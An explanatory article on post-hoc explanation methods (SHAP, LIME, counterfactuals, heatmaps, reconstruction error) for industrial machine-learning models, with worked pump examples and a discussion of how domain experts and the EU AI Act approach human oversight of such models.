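# Post-hoc explanations of industrial machine-learning models and their use for oversight by domain experts

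## Industrial models, their explanations and the overseer's tasks

Factories, power plants and process plants use many machine-learning models, which are programs fitted to past data instead of written rule by rule. These models estimate when a machine will fail, flag unusual readings, forecast values that no instrument measures continuously and identify defective products. The accurate ones are often hard to interpret. A neural network, for example, may process several hundred sensor signals using millions of fitted numbers and return a single score. A post-hoc explanation is an account of that score produced by a separate procedure after training, usually a ranked list of sensor readings or a picture with some regions coloured in. Developers offer these explanations to domain experts, hoping that they can then catch the model's errors. Domain experts here are people trained in the plant,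 machine or product but not in machine learning. Their ability to catch errors depends on the model, the person and, most of all, the specific task they are given as overseers.

### Four kinds of model and the people who use them

Failure prediction is the most familiar use. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from pulp and paper making in EXPLAIN, a research project on explainable AI (XAI) for industrial staff. Sensors record vibration from the rotating parts of large machines. A model uses the recordings to make predictions and recommend actions, which the mill's operators accept or reject. Vibration analysts, who know the critical variables, help build and check the model. The people who act on a warning also draw on facts that no vibration signal contains. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami,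 Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) points out that repairing a wind turbine takes spare parts, transport to the site, available staff and weather calm enough for work on a tall tower, and that nobody can formalise all of that for a computer. It argues that a maintenance system's value depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what people do in response.

Breakdowns are rare, and nobody can list in advance every way a machine may go wrong. An anomaly detection model therefore learns what normal operation looks like, from the history of one machine or a fleet of similar machines, and scores each new stretch of data by its distance from normal. A high score indicates an anomaly, which Pashami and colleagues define as a significant deviation from the usual. An anomaly is a fault only if the deviation goes beyond what is acceptable for the equipment, and a fault is a failure only if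 it permanently disrupts the machine's function. If a compressor in a chemical plant gets a high score, for example, the control room operator may know that the crew switched to another product an hour earlier, which would make the reading unusual but harmless.

A soft sensor is a model that forecasts a process value. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), most of them researchers at the automation company ABB, use the term in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* for estimates of physical or chemical properties that a plant cannot measure directly or constantly. For example, a laboratory might test the purity of a distilled product twice a shift, and the soft sensor would estimate it between tests from temperatures, pressures and flows. The operator uses the estimate to control the process, and the process engineer may use it when changing a recipe. Either of them may know that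 this week's raw material came from a new supplier, or that one of the thermometers reads two degrees high.

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each part on the line and a model labels it good or defective. An inspector reviews the rejects and perhaps a sample of the parts that passed. She can tell that a dark streak is oil and will wipe off, or that a tiny pore sits on a sealing face and will leak.

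Drawing on their own project experience, Kotriwala and colleagues at ABB describe how these people differ in expertise and in how long they have to think. Plant operators usually have to respond quickly to short-term problems, and their expertise depends heavily on experience in the particular plant. Process and automation engineers have a stronger theoretical background and work on slower problems of quality and efficiency. Maintenance engineers who plan months ahead have time and, in the group's judgement, enough expertise to tell whether the model's output is correct. The group offers its wider claims about industrial explanations as theses that still need empirical testing. They also note that automated plants need little intervention during stable production, but operators get very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. A model is also likely to have the least data for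 those conditions.

### Post-hoc explanations and models readable by design

Some models are readable by design and need no separate explanation. With a linear formula of five inputs or a short decision tree, anyone who can follow the arithmetic can read the model itself and see exactly how it produces its output. However, a linear formula with four hundred inputs is no easier to take in than a neural network.

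A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misrepresent it. The main types are feature attribution (scores that divide an output among the inputs, as in SHAP and LIME), heatmaps for images, and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to a case that would have produced a different output. Faubel and colleagues suggest counterfactual explanations for a mill operator who expected a different recommendation and wants to know why the model did not give it.

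Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as an alert on pump 7, while a global explanation concerns the whole model, for example a ranking of the sensors that matter most across a year of predictions. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that local explanations matter most in process plants, because staff have little time and mostly face single decisions. This is plausible for an operator responding to an alert, but less so for finding faults that run through the whole model, which may show up only when someone compares many cases. Faubel and colleagues propose a life cycle that includes both kinds of explanation. Domain experts review the model's reasoning before release, and operators get explanations of individual outputs afterwards.

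### Faithful, true of the machine, understood

People who praise an explanation may mean that it is faithful, that it is true of the machine, or that a person understands it. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. It is true of the machine if the reading it names is related to the wear, the leak or the impurity. An explanation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

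In an invented example, a plant trains a model to predict bearing failures. Most failures in its records happened in summer because the plant ran at higher load in those months. Nobody recorded the load, so the model relies on outdoor temperature. An attribution method then identifies outdoor temperature as the largest contributor to today's warning. This explanation is faithful to the model, which does use that reading, but false as an account of the machine, because warm air did not wear out the bearing. The technician may also misunderstand the explanation, conclude that the bearing is overheating and order a fan.

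A less accurate attribution method might instead credit the warning to vibration. The technician would accept this explanation because worn bearings vibrate, and the defect in the model would go unnoticed. An explanation that conflicts with what the technician knows is therefore more useful for oversight, because it can expose such a defect. Agreement between an explanation and an expert's knowledge is evidence for the model only if the explanation is faithful. When they disagree, the model, the explanation method or the expert may be at fault.

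The industrial literature does not always distinguish between these claims. Pashami and colleagues want explanations to help staff locate the affected component, judge how serious the deviation is, choose among repair plans and find out why the problem arose. Most of this information is about the machine, and a method that reports which inputs a model used cannot provide it without further assumptions about how closely the model tracks the physics. They also quote two definitions of interpretability from earlier work. The first is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and the second is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. The second has the advantage that an experimenter can test it by hiding the output and asking people to predict it from the explanation (forward simulation). Asking people whether they feel they understand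 does not measure how well they can predict the result.

### The overseer's four tasks

Oversight means judging a model's outputs, detecting when it is wrong or unfit, and being able to do something about it. For someone in a plant it comes down to four tasks:

1. **Accept or reject one output.** A technician reads a bearing warning and decides whether to open the machine.
2. **Notice a faulty model.** The model may be right for the wrong reason, or wrong in a systematic way. An inspection model could learn to recognise defective parts by the chalk ring that inspectors drew around the defect in the training photographs.
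3. **Know when conditions have left the model's range.** The plant has changed, and the data from which the model learned no longer describe it.
4. **Overrule, stop or report.** The person acts on the judgement, and somebody with the means to repair the model hears about it.

Drift makes the range problem routine in industry. Faubel and colleagues give heat-exchanger fouling and pump wear as examples of changes that slowly alter the relation a model has learned. A new material supplier or a drifting sensor changes the input data. Statistical tests detect some of these changes, but the shift supervisor who signed for a new material knows about it before any test can detect it. An explanation of a single output may not help much here, because an attribution method will divide up the output even for a case unlike anything in the training data.

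This list is wider than some definitions of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats monitoring of system performance as an additional duty outside oversight itself. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) confines the term to human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction. In a plant, a narrow definition would leave out much of what domain experts could contribute, since a person who sees the same model's alerts every day for a year is well placed to notice a pattern in its errors.

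### Why trust is not one of the tasks

Much of the industrial case for explanations is about trust. Faubel and colleagues report that staff bypass deployed models when accuracy and explainability fall short of their expectations. Kotriwala and colleagues note that operators have lost confidence in model-predictive control, software that sets a process by forecasting its behaviour, and have switched it off. They expect operators to do the same with black-box models that lack explanations. This is a real problem for a company that has paid for a model, but it concerns uptake rather than oversight. An explanation can raise trust even when the model is wrong, and one that raises trust in all outputs equally makes oversight worse.

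Studies of oversight should measure whether people rely on the model when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 warnings. A technician who accepts them all makes 10 errors. A more sceptical colleague rejects 20 warnings, 6 of which were wrong. She makes 18 errors, because she accepts 4 wrong warnings and rejects 14 correct ones. But if following a wrong output does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, his errors add up to 50 units of harm and hers to 34. A study that reports only overall accuracy, or only agreement with the model, can therefore miss what matters in a plant.

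Good models make oversight harder. Sterz and colleagues draw on psychological research into automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. This bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to attend to other work. If doing so has no bad consequences for a while, "learned carelessness" can set in.

### What EU law requires

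The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns parts of this into legal duties, though only for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 obliges the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, to make its operation transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be in a position to:

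- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The law's requirements closely match the four tasks, but it prescribes no explanation method, and Article 14 sets no test for whether the overseers succeed.

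Most of the models described above probably fall outside these duties. An industrial system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water (Annex III of the Act). It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, such as pressure equipment, or a safety component of one (Annex I). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. It excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that sorts out scratched panels is therefore not a safety component, whereas a model that guards against overpressure in a boiler would be.

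The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those classified under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those classified under Annex I. Systems whose type and model reached the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply.

The European Union moved machinery, the category closest to the factory floor, to a section of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the section of the Act containing Articles 13 and 14. These must apply by 2 August 2028. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so the duty to appoint competent, trained overseers with authority need not carry over.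 For systems outside the high-risk class, Article 4 still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

### When oversight works, and whether to count on it

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system and does not define the word. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, propose a definition. An overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

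- causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control: she can decide on that action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

The conditions deliberately leave open how much is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts. They are useful for sorting the factors that help or hinder oversight. In the paper's overview, measures that make a system understandable contribute to epistemic access but to none of the other three conditions. Even a perfect explanation does not help an operator who isn't allowed to stop the line, or one who stops overriding the model because every override requires a report. The paper raises this second possibility in its discussion of accountability. It also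 warns of role conflicts. In a plant, the person who oversees the model is often also responsible for throughput. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops and the psychology of work design, extends the scheme by arguing that overseers who find the job motivating and satisfying are more likely to have fitting intentions.

Green compared 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms with the research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of that research suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies describe. They override good outputs and follow bad ones. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. Green does not think explanations solve the problem, since several experiments found that they also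 raised trust in wrong recommendations. He concludes that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes things worse, because it makes a flawed system seem safe and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the person using it. He argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn.

Green's evidence comes largely from courts, police and welfare offices. In a plant, staff often learn whether the model was right, because a technician can open the bearing housing and the laboratory can test the purity, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what would have happened on release. Green also argues, following the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, that it makes little sense to have people check a system that outperforms them. This argument is weaker where the person has information the model lacks. But his point about blame applies fully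 to plants. Kotriwala and colleagues write that responsibility for the decision stays with the human, which is exactly the arrangement that worries him.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it would be rash to dismiss oversight before anyone has defined effective oversight. They cite cases in which people caught a system's errors, and designs that help them do so. In one design, the model offers a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, and a person chooses only when the set holds more than one. Green partly agrees. He mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many algorithmic errors, and he says that how well oversight can work is an open empirical question, though he doubts that training can remove automation bias.

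The two positions are closer than they seem. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, public agencies justify its use in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. Public approval has no obvious counterpart in a private factory, but the requirement for evidence can apply there too. A company that relies on technicians to catch a model's errors using attribution scores should first show that they do catch them.

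## How explanations are computed from sensor readings and images

Most post-hoc methods change some of the model's inputs, run the model again and record how the output changes. They differ in which inputs they change, what they replace the original values with, and how they condense the results into a few numbers or colours. These choices determine what a technician can validly conclude from a bar in a chart or a red patch on an image, and two correct explanations of the same warning can show different numbers.

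An invented pump makes the differences visible. Its model takes two features (a feature is one input to a model), bearing vibration and bearing temperature, and returns a failure score between 0 and 1:

| | Normal temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal vibration** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **High vibration** | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Today both readings are high and the score is 0.80. High vibration alone adds 0.20 to the normal score and high temperature alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. The remaining 0.40 comes from the combination. A chart with one number per sensor can't show a joint effect separately, so each method has to assign that 0.40 to one or both sensors.

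### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the average amount by which the profit rises when she joins the colleagues who are already there. To explain a model, a program treats the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for attributions of this kind. The formula for feature *i* is:

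$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and |*S*| is the size of that group. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have today's values and all others have normal values. The square bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible feature orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The formula is equivalent to taking every possible order, switching the features one at a time from their normal values to today's, and averaging the change in output when *i* is switched.

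The pump has two features and so only two orders:

| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Temperature first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The technician sees a bar chart that starts at the normal score of 0.10, rises by 0.40 for vibration and 0.30 for temperature, and ends at today's score of 0.80. The two attributions sum exactly to the difference between the scores, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that add up one attribution per feature, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second is that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before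 in every combination of features.

The vibration bar shows vibration's share of the rise in the score, which differs from how much the score would drop if the vibration were fixed. The bar is 0.40, but the table of scores shows that returning only the vibration to normal lowers the pump's score from 0.80 to 0.20, a cut of 0.60. Returning only the temperature to normal cuts the score by 0.50. These two cuts add up to 1.10, more than the whole rise, because each includes the full joint effect of 0.40. The Shapley value splits the joint effect in half, so vibration gets its own 0.20 plus another 0.20.

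Even the 0.60 is only a change in the model's score, and the pump itself may be no safer. *General pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation methods for machine learning models*, by Molnar, König and colleagues, lists unjustified causal interpretations among the mistakes people make with such methods.

One remedy is to show the joint effect separately. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compute SHAP interaction values, a grid with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the joint effects of pairs off it. For the pump, the grid would contain 0.20 for vibration, 0.10 for temperature and 0.40 for the pair, split equally between two cells. A technician could then work out that normal vibration would remove 0.60, its own 0.20 plus the joint 0.40. But a machine with 50 sensors has 1,225 pairs, too many to read during an alarm.

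### The choice of baseline

Few models can run with an input missing, so a program that "removes" a feature has to replace its value with another. The replacement values are called the baseline. In the pump calculation, the baseline was a single record with normal readings. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version of the calculation Baseline Shapley.

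Software often uses a set of past records instead and averages the results. Suppose both readings were normal in 80% of the pump's records, and in the other 20% vibration was high and temperature normal because the pump was running at an awkward flow rate. Compared with a record of the second kind, today's vibration is no different, so it gets 0 and temperature gets the whole difference of 0.50. Averaged over all records, vibration gets 0.32 and temperature 0.34. The order of the bars is now reversed, although neither the pump nor the model has changed. A technician needs to know which chart is on the screen, because the first shows why the score is higher than in normal operation and the second shows why it is higher than usual for this pump.

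Lundberg and Lee's proof identifies a single method only after someone has chosen how to remove a feature. There are many ways to do that, and they give very different results, so Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any particular chart. That seems right. It doesn't make the charts useless, but it does mean they should display the baseline.

The choice of baseline affects how accurately Shapley values measure a wind turbine's power loss from a known fault. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) trained a small neural network to predict a turbine's output from wind speed, air density, turbulence and yaw misalignment, the angle between the wind and the direction the turbine faces. They added artificial misalignment to the data, so they knew how much it reduced the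 power output, and then computed Shapley values with three baselines. Setting every input to zero misstated the loss, as did using the average of the training data, which is the usual choice. The third baseline combined the typical weather for the given wind speed with zero misalignment, as on a healthy turbine, and gave a result clearly closer to the true loss.

They then explained the turbine's output at two real moments with the same wind speed. In February the turbine produced about 40 kilowatts more than its learned power curve predicted, and in September roughly 100 kilowatts less. The attributions showed that favourable weather had hidden significant misalignment in February, and that the September shortfall came from the weather. A crew that went by output alone would have inspected the turbine at the wrong time. Setting the third baseline required knowing what sensor readings to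 expect from a healthy turbine, but no knowledge of machine learning. Process engineers are probably better placed to choose a baseline than the developers who normally do it.

The program can draw replacement values from all past records, or only from records that fit the readings it has left unchanged. The choice affects the results when sensor readings are correlated. Chen and colleagues call these results marginal and conditional Shapley values, respectively. They recommend marginal values for finding out which inputs the model's formula uses, and conditional values for finding out which inputs carry information about its output.

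### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP make the computation feasible

The exact calculation for the pump takes four runs of the model, one for each combination of readings. Each additional sensor doubles the number of runs, so 20 sensors take more than a million and 300 take about 10⁹⁰. The calculation is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so no known method can do it efficiently for every model.

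KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, approximates the values for any kind of model:

1. It draws a manageable number of combinations at random.
2. For each combination it keeps today's values for the chosen features, fills in the others from the baseline and runs the model.
3. It fits a linear formula with one on/off switch per feature to the outputs. The coefficients are the attributions.

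The fit gives most weight to combinations with very few or very many features switched on. With ten sensors, a combination with one reading switched on counts 70 times as much as one with five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients equal the Shapley values, provided the program tries all combinations. On the pump, the formula has to return 0.10 with both switches off and 0.80 with both on, so the coefficients must sum to 0.70. The coefficients that best fit the other two combinations are again 0.40 for vibration and 0.30 for temperature. An additive chart of correct Shapley values can still be a poor substitute for the model. Here the formula gives 0.50 for high vibration alone, where the model's score is 0.30, and 0.40 for high temperature alone, where the model's score is 0.20.

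Because the feature combinations are sampled at random, two runs on the same alarm can give slightly different contributions for each feature. Chen and colleagues measured how fast several sampling methods approach the exact values. On data with 10 and 79 features, the fastest was a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each combination with the one containing all the other features. With 280 features, which is closer to the size of many plant models, methods that take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most were faster.

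TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but it works only for models made of decision trees. These trees sort a case by a series of threshold questions, such as whether vibration exceeds 5 millimetres per second, and each path ends in a score. Only the features on a path can affect its score, so TreeSHAP calculates the attributions path by path and adds them up over all the trees. This gives exact values in a time that grows in proportion to the size of the trees. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling for their data on 10,745 kidney patient visits would have taken almost two days of processor time for basic explanations and more than three years for interaction values.

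TreeSHAP has two versions. One fills in removed features with values from a set of baseline records. The other needs no baseline records; where a tree splits on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. The two versions can give different numbers for the same alarm, so the label "SHAP" on a control-room chart does not fully identify the calculation.

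### LIME

LIME also fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour, but only near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for models of any type. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the standard software does with numerical data such as sensor readings:

1. It divides each sensor's range into four bins with equal numbers of training records.
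2. It makes up a large number of new records. For each sensor it picks a bin at random and then a value inside that bin.
3. It runs the model on all of these records.
4. It weights each record by its similarity to the real case. The more sensors fall in the same bin as today's reading, the higher the weight.
5. It fits a linear formula with one term per sensor, which is on if the sensor is in today's bin and off otherwise.

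The user sees the largest coefficients as a bar chart. Each bar is labelled with a range, such as "vibration above 5.2", and its colour shows whether a value in that range raises or lowers the score.

For the pump, two bins per sensor are enough, normal and high. Suppose the weight halves with every sensor that differs from today's state. The case with both readings high then has weight 1, the two cases with one high reading have 0.5 each, and the case with both normal has 0.25. The fit gives 0.47 for vibration and 0.37 for temperature. These sum to 0.83 instead of 0.70, and the fitted formula returns 0.76 for today's case instead of 0.80. Unlike SHAP, LIME does not require the bars to add up.

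LIME can give vibration any coefficient between 0.40 and 0.60, depending on the width of the neighbourhood, which in practice is often the software's default. If the weights fall off very steeply, the two coefficients approach 0.60 and 0.50, the effects of returning a single reading to normal. If all records count equally, the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.30, which equal the Shapley values because there are only two features.

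*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that LIME picks the bins at random, so the made-up records spread over the whole operating range, and only the weighting makes the fit favour records near the real case. An explanation for a pump at full load can therefore partly reflect what the model does at idle.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear formula that fits well if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. This would help a technician, because a poor fit is a reason to disregard the bars.

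LIME and SHAP at least both rank vibration first in the pump example, but on real data they may not agree on the top input. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), which concerns models that rate prospects for oil and gas drilling, notes that the two methods can rank the same inputs completely differently.

### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose the plant raises an alarm when the pump's score reaches 0.50, and today's score is 0.80. The score would be 0.20 if vibration were normal and 0.30 if temperature were normal, with the other reading unchanged. Either change alone would prevent the alarm, so each is a counterfactual explanation. The technician reads a sentence such as "With vibration at 3 instead of 6 millimetres per second, there would have been no alarm."

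The bars of 0.40 and 0.30 do not show this. If the plant lowered the threshold to 0.25, a normal vibration reading would still clear the alarm but a normal temperature reading would not, and the bars would not change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes two measures that capture the difference, necessity and sufficiency. A reading is necessary for an output to the extent that changing it alone can alter the output. It is sufficient to the extent that the output stays the same when it is fixed and everything else varies. At a threshold of 0.50, both high readings are necessary for the alarm and neither is sufficient.

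With hundreds of sensors, a program has to search for the change in readings that would give the desired score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats this search as a trade-off between how far the model's score is from the desired score and how far the changed case is from the real one. The program adjusts the readings to make the weighted total of these two distances small, then puts more weight on the score distance and repeats until the score is close enough to the desired one.

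The method divides each change by the feature's usual spread, so that millimetres per second can be compared with degrees, and then adds up the results. The spread is the median distance of past readings from their median. Suppose the pump's vibration has a spread of 0.5 and its temperature a spread of 2 degrees. Lowering vibration from 6 to 3 counts as 6 units of change, while lowering temperature from 80 to 70 counts as only 5. The search would therefore return the temperature change, although vibration has the longer bar on the SHAP chart. Adding up the changes this way also tends to produce answers that alter only a few readings, which are easier to understand.

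Reporting only the nearest counterfactual can mislead the technician. If he reads only that a lower temperature would have cleared the alarm, he may conclude that vibration played no part. The 2017 paper therefore recommends offering several different counterfactuals, and later software such as DiCE is designed to generate a varied set.

As the paper stresses, a counterfactual also describes only the model. Blowing cold air at the pump's temperature sensor will clear the alarm without fixing the bearing. The search may also return a physically impossible state, such as full flow with the motor off, unless someone has ruled it out. The problem is worse for photographs, because changes too small to see can flip an image model's label. The nearest "faultless" version of a cracked part may therefore be a picture that still shows the crack.

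### Permutation importance and partial dependence for whole models

An engineer who has to approve a model needs to know how it behaves across thousands of cases. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each sensor. A program measures the model's error on past records with known outcomes, then shuffles one sensor's readings among the records and measures the error again. Shuffling vibration, for example, gives each record a vibration reading from some other day. Suppose the pump model caught 90 of 100 past failures before shuffling, 40 after shuffling vibration and 55 after shuffling temperature. The importance of vibration is then 50 additional missed failures, and that of temperature is 35. The engineer can rank the sensors by importance, but the ranking doesn't show whether high or low readings raise the model's score.

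SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations use only the model's outputs. Permutation importance also uses the actual outcomes, so it should be calculated on data the model did not see in training, as mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* advises. On the training data, a sensor may look important only because the model has memorised its readings.

SHAP values can serve a similar purpose if a program computes them for every record and averages their sizes. Lundberg and colleagues divided a model's error, instead of its output, among the features to find which inputs were degrading a hospital's model over time. In a plant, the same calculation could help locate a drifting sensor.

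A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of an input's effect on a model's score. To plot the effect of vibration in a pump model, the program sets vibration to one value in every record, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model and averages the scores. It repeats this for other values and draws a curve through the averages. This curve can hide differences between records. For example, high vibration might raise the score from 0.20 to 0.80 when the pump's temperature is high, but only from 0.10 to 0.30 when it is not. If temperature was high in 20% of the records, the curve rises from 0.12 to 0.40, which matches neither group. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots show these differences by drawing one line per record.

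*Local Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing* (Mehdiyev and Fettke, 2020) combines ICE plots with Shapley values to explain a neural network's predictions for a maker of tools and fixtures. The network predicts whether a part will pass inspection from features such as the number of process steps and the energy used per step. The explanations are meant for production planners who have little experience with machine learning and want to check whether the model's outputs fit what they know. Mehdiyev and Fettke demonstrated the method on partly artificial data because too little production data was available.

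A process engineer can compare such curves with physics, and software can do part of this automatically. Letzgus and Müller computed attributions for many models of four wind turbines and for a simple physical formula, then measured how closely the two sets agreed. Among models trained on three months of data or less, the error on validation data from the same period was only weakly correlated with the error over a full test year (0.26). Agreement with the physical formula was a much better predictor, with higher agreement linked to lower test-year error (−0.63). This is encouraging for detecting faulty models before release, although no engineer made any judgments in this test, and few industrial processes have a formula as well established as that of a wind turbine.

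### Heatmaps from gradients and heatmaps of anomalies

In visual inspection the features are pixels, which an inspector can't interpret individually. Heatmap methods therefore colour the image according to each region's score. Many of them use gradients, the rates at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. If the pump's score varies smoothly between the four values in the first table, the gradients at today's readings are 0.60 for vibration and 0.50 for temperature, per full range from normal to high. These methods are fast because one backward pass through a neural network computes the gradients for all pixels.

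The simplest heatmap shows the gradient at each pixel. It marks where a slight change in brightness would alter the "defective" score most, and it usually looks like scattered dots. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and Najmi compare with Shapley values, starts from a baseline picture, such as a black one. The program moves in small steps from the baseline to the real photograph, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. On the smooth version of the pump, this gives 0.40 and 0.30, the same as the Shapley values.

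Grad-CAM works with larger regions. An image network first turns the photograph into a stack of coarse maps, each of which records where a certain visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM proceeds in four steps:

1. It computes how strongly the "defective" score depends on each map and uses the average gradient as that map's weight.
2. It adds up the weighted maps.
3. It discards negative values, which count against the label.
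4. It stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

The inspector sees a soft red patch over the region whose patterns supported the label. In a typical network, the coarse maps have 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A pore three pixels wide therefore produces a patch many times its size, and the inspector cannot tell from the patch whether the model responded to the pore or to the edge next to it.

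Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, splitting it at every layer among the units that contributed. Other methods cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. LIME, for example, divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and fits its linear formula to the resulting scores. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, finds that Grad-CAM and LRP are fast enough for nearly real-time inspection but give coarse explanations. LIME, SHAP and RISE (which also covers parts of the image) give finer detail but are slower and less robust.

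Two limits follow from the way these heatmaps work. Chen and colleagues point out that pixels matching the baseline can get no credit, so with a black baseline a black pore may stay uncoloured even if the model relied on it. Highlighting patches also cannot explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole picture, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. In a factory, the same problem would arise with a model that reacts to the brightness of a newly installed lamp.

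Red areas on an anomaly heatmap show where a product differs from a faultless one. Engineers train the model only on photographs of faultless products. Given a photograph of a new part, the model either reconstructs how the part would look without a fault and subtracts this reconstruction from the photograph, or compares each patch of the photograph with stored patches from good parts. In many systems the overall anomaly score is the highest value on the map, so the map is part of the model's output, even though it looks like a post-hoc explanation.

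The difference between gradient and anomaly heatmaps matters when an inspector looks for faulty models. For example, inspectors once drew chalk rings around defects in the training photographs. If a gradient heatmap highlights the chalk, the model has learned to treat chalk as a sign of a defect, and the inspector should report it. An anomaly model whose heatmap highlights the chalk is working as intended, because it marks features that faultless products lack, including a harmless streak of oil.

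### Reconstruction error and contribution plots

Anomaly detectors for sensor data often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Engineers train it on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum over all sensors of the squared difference between the actual and the rebuilt reading. Since the score is a sum, each sensor's contribution to it can serve as an explanation.

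*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a display for explaining anomalies, developed with ten years of records from a 900-megawatt unit at a power plant in Boxberg, Germany. The program adds up each sensor's error over the duration of an anomaly and shows each sensor's share of the total in a ring chart. When an operator selects a sensor, the display plots its actual signal alongside the autoencoder's reconstruction, which approximates the normal signal. Dix and colleagues present the reconstruction as close to a counterfactual explanation, but note that a real one would require a separate search, while the reconstruction requires no extra computation.

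These shares are a faithful explanation of the anomaly score because the score is their sum. They do not explain why the network expected 62 degrees rather than 70.

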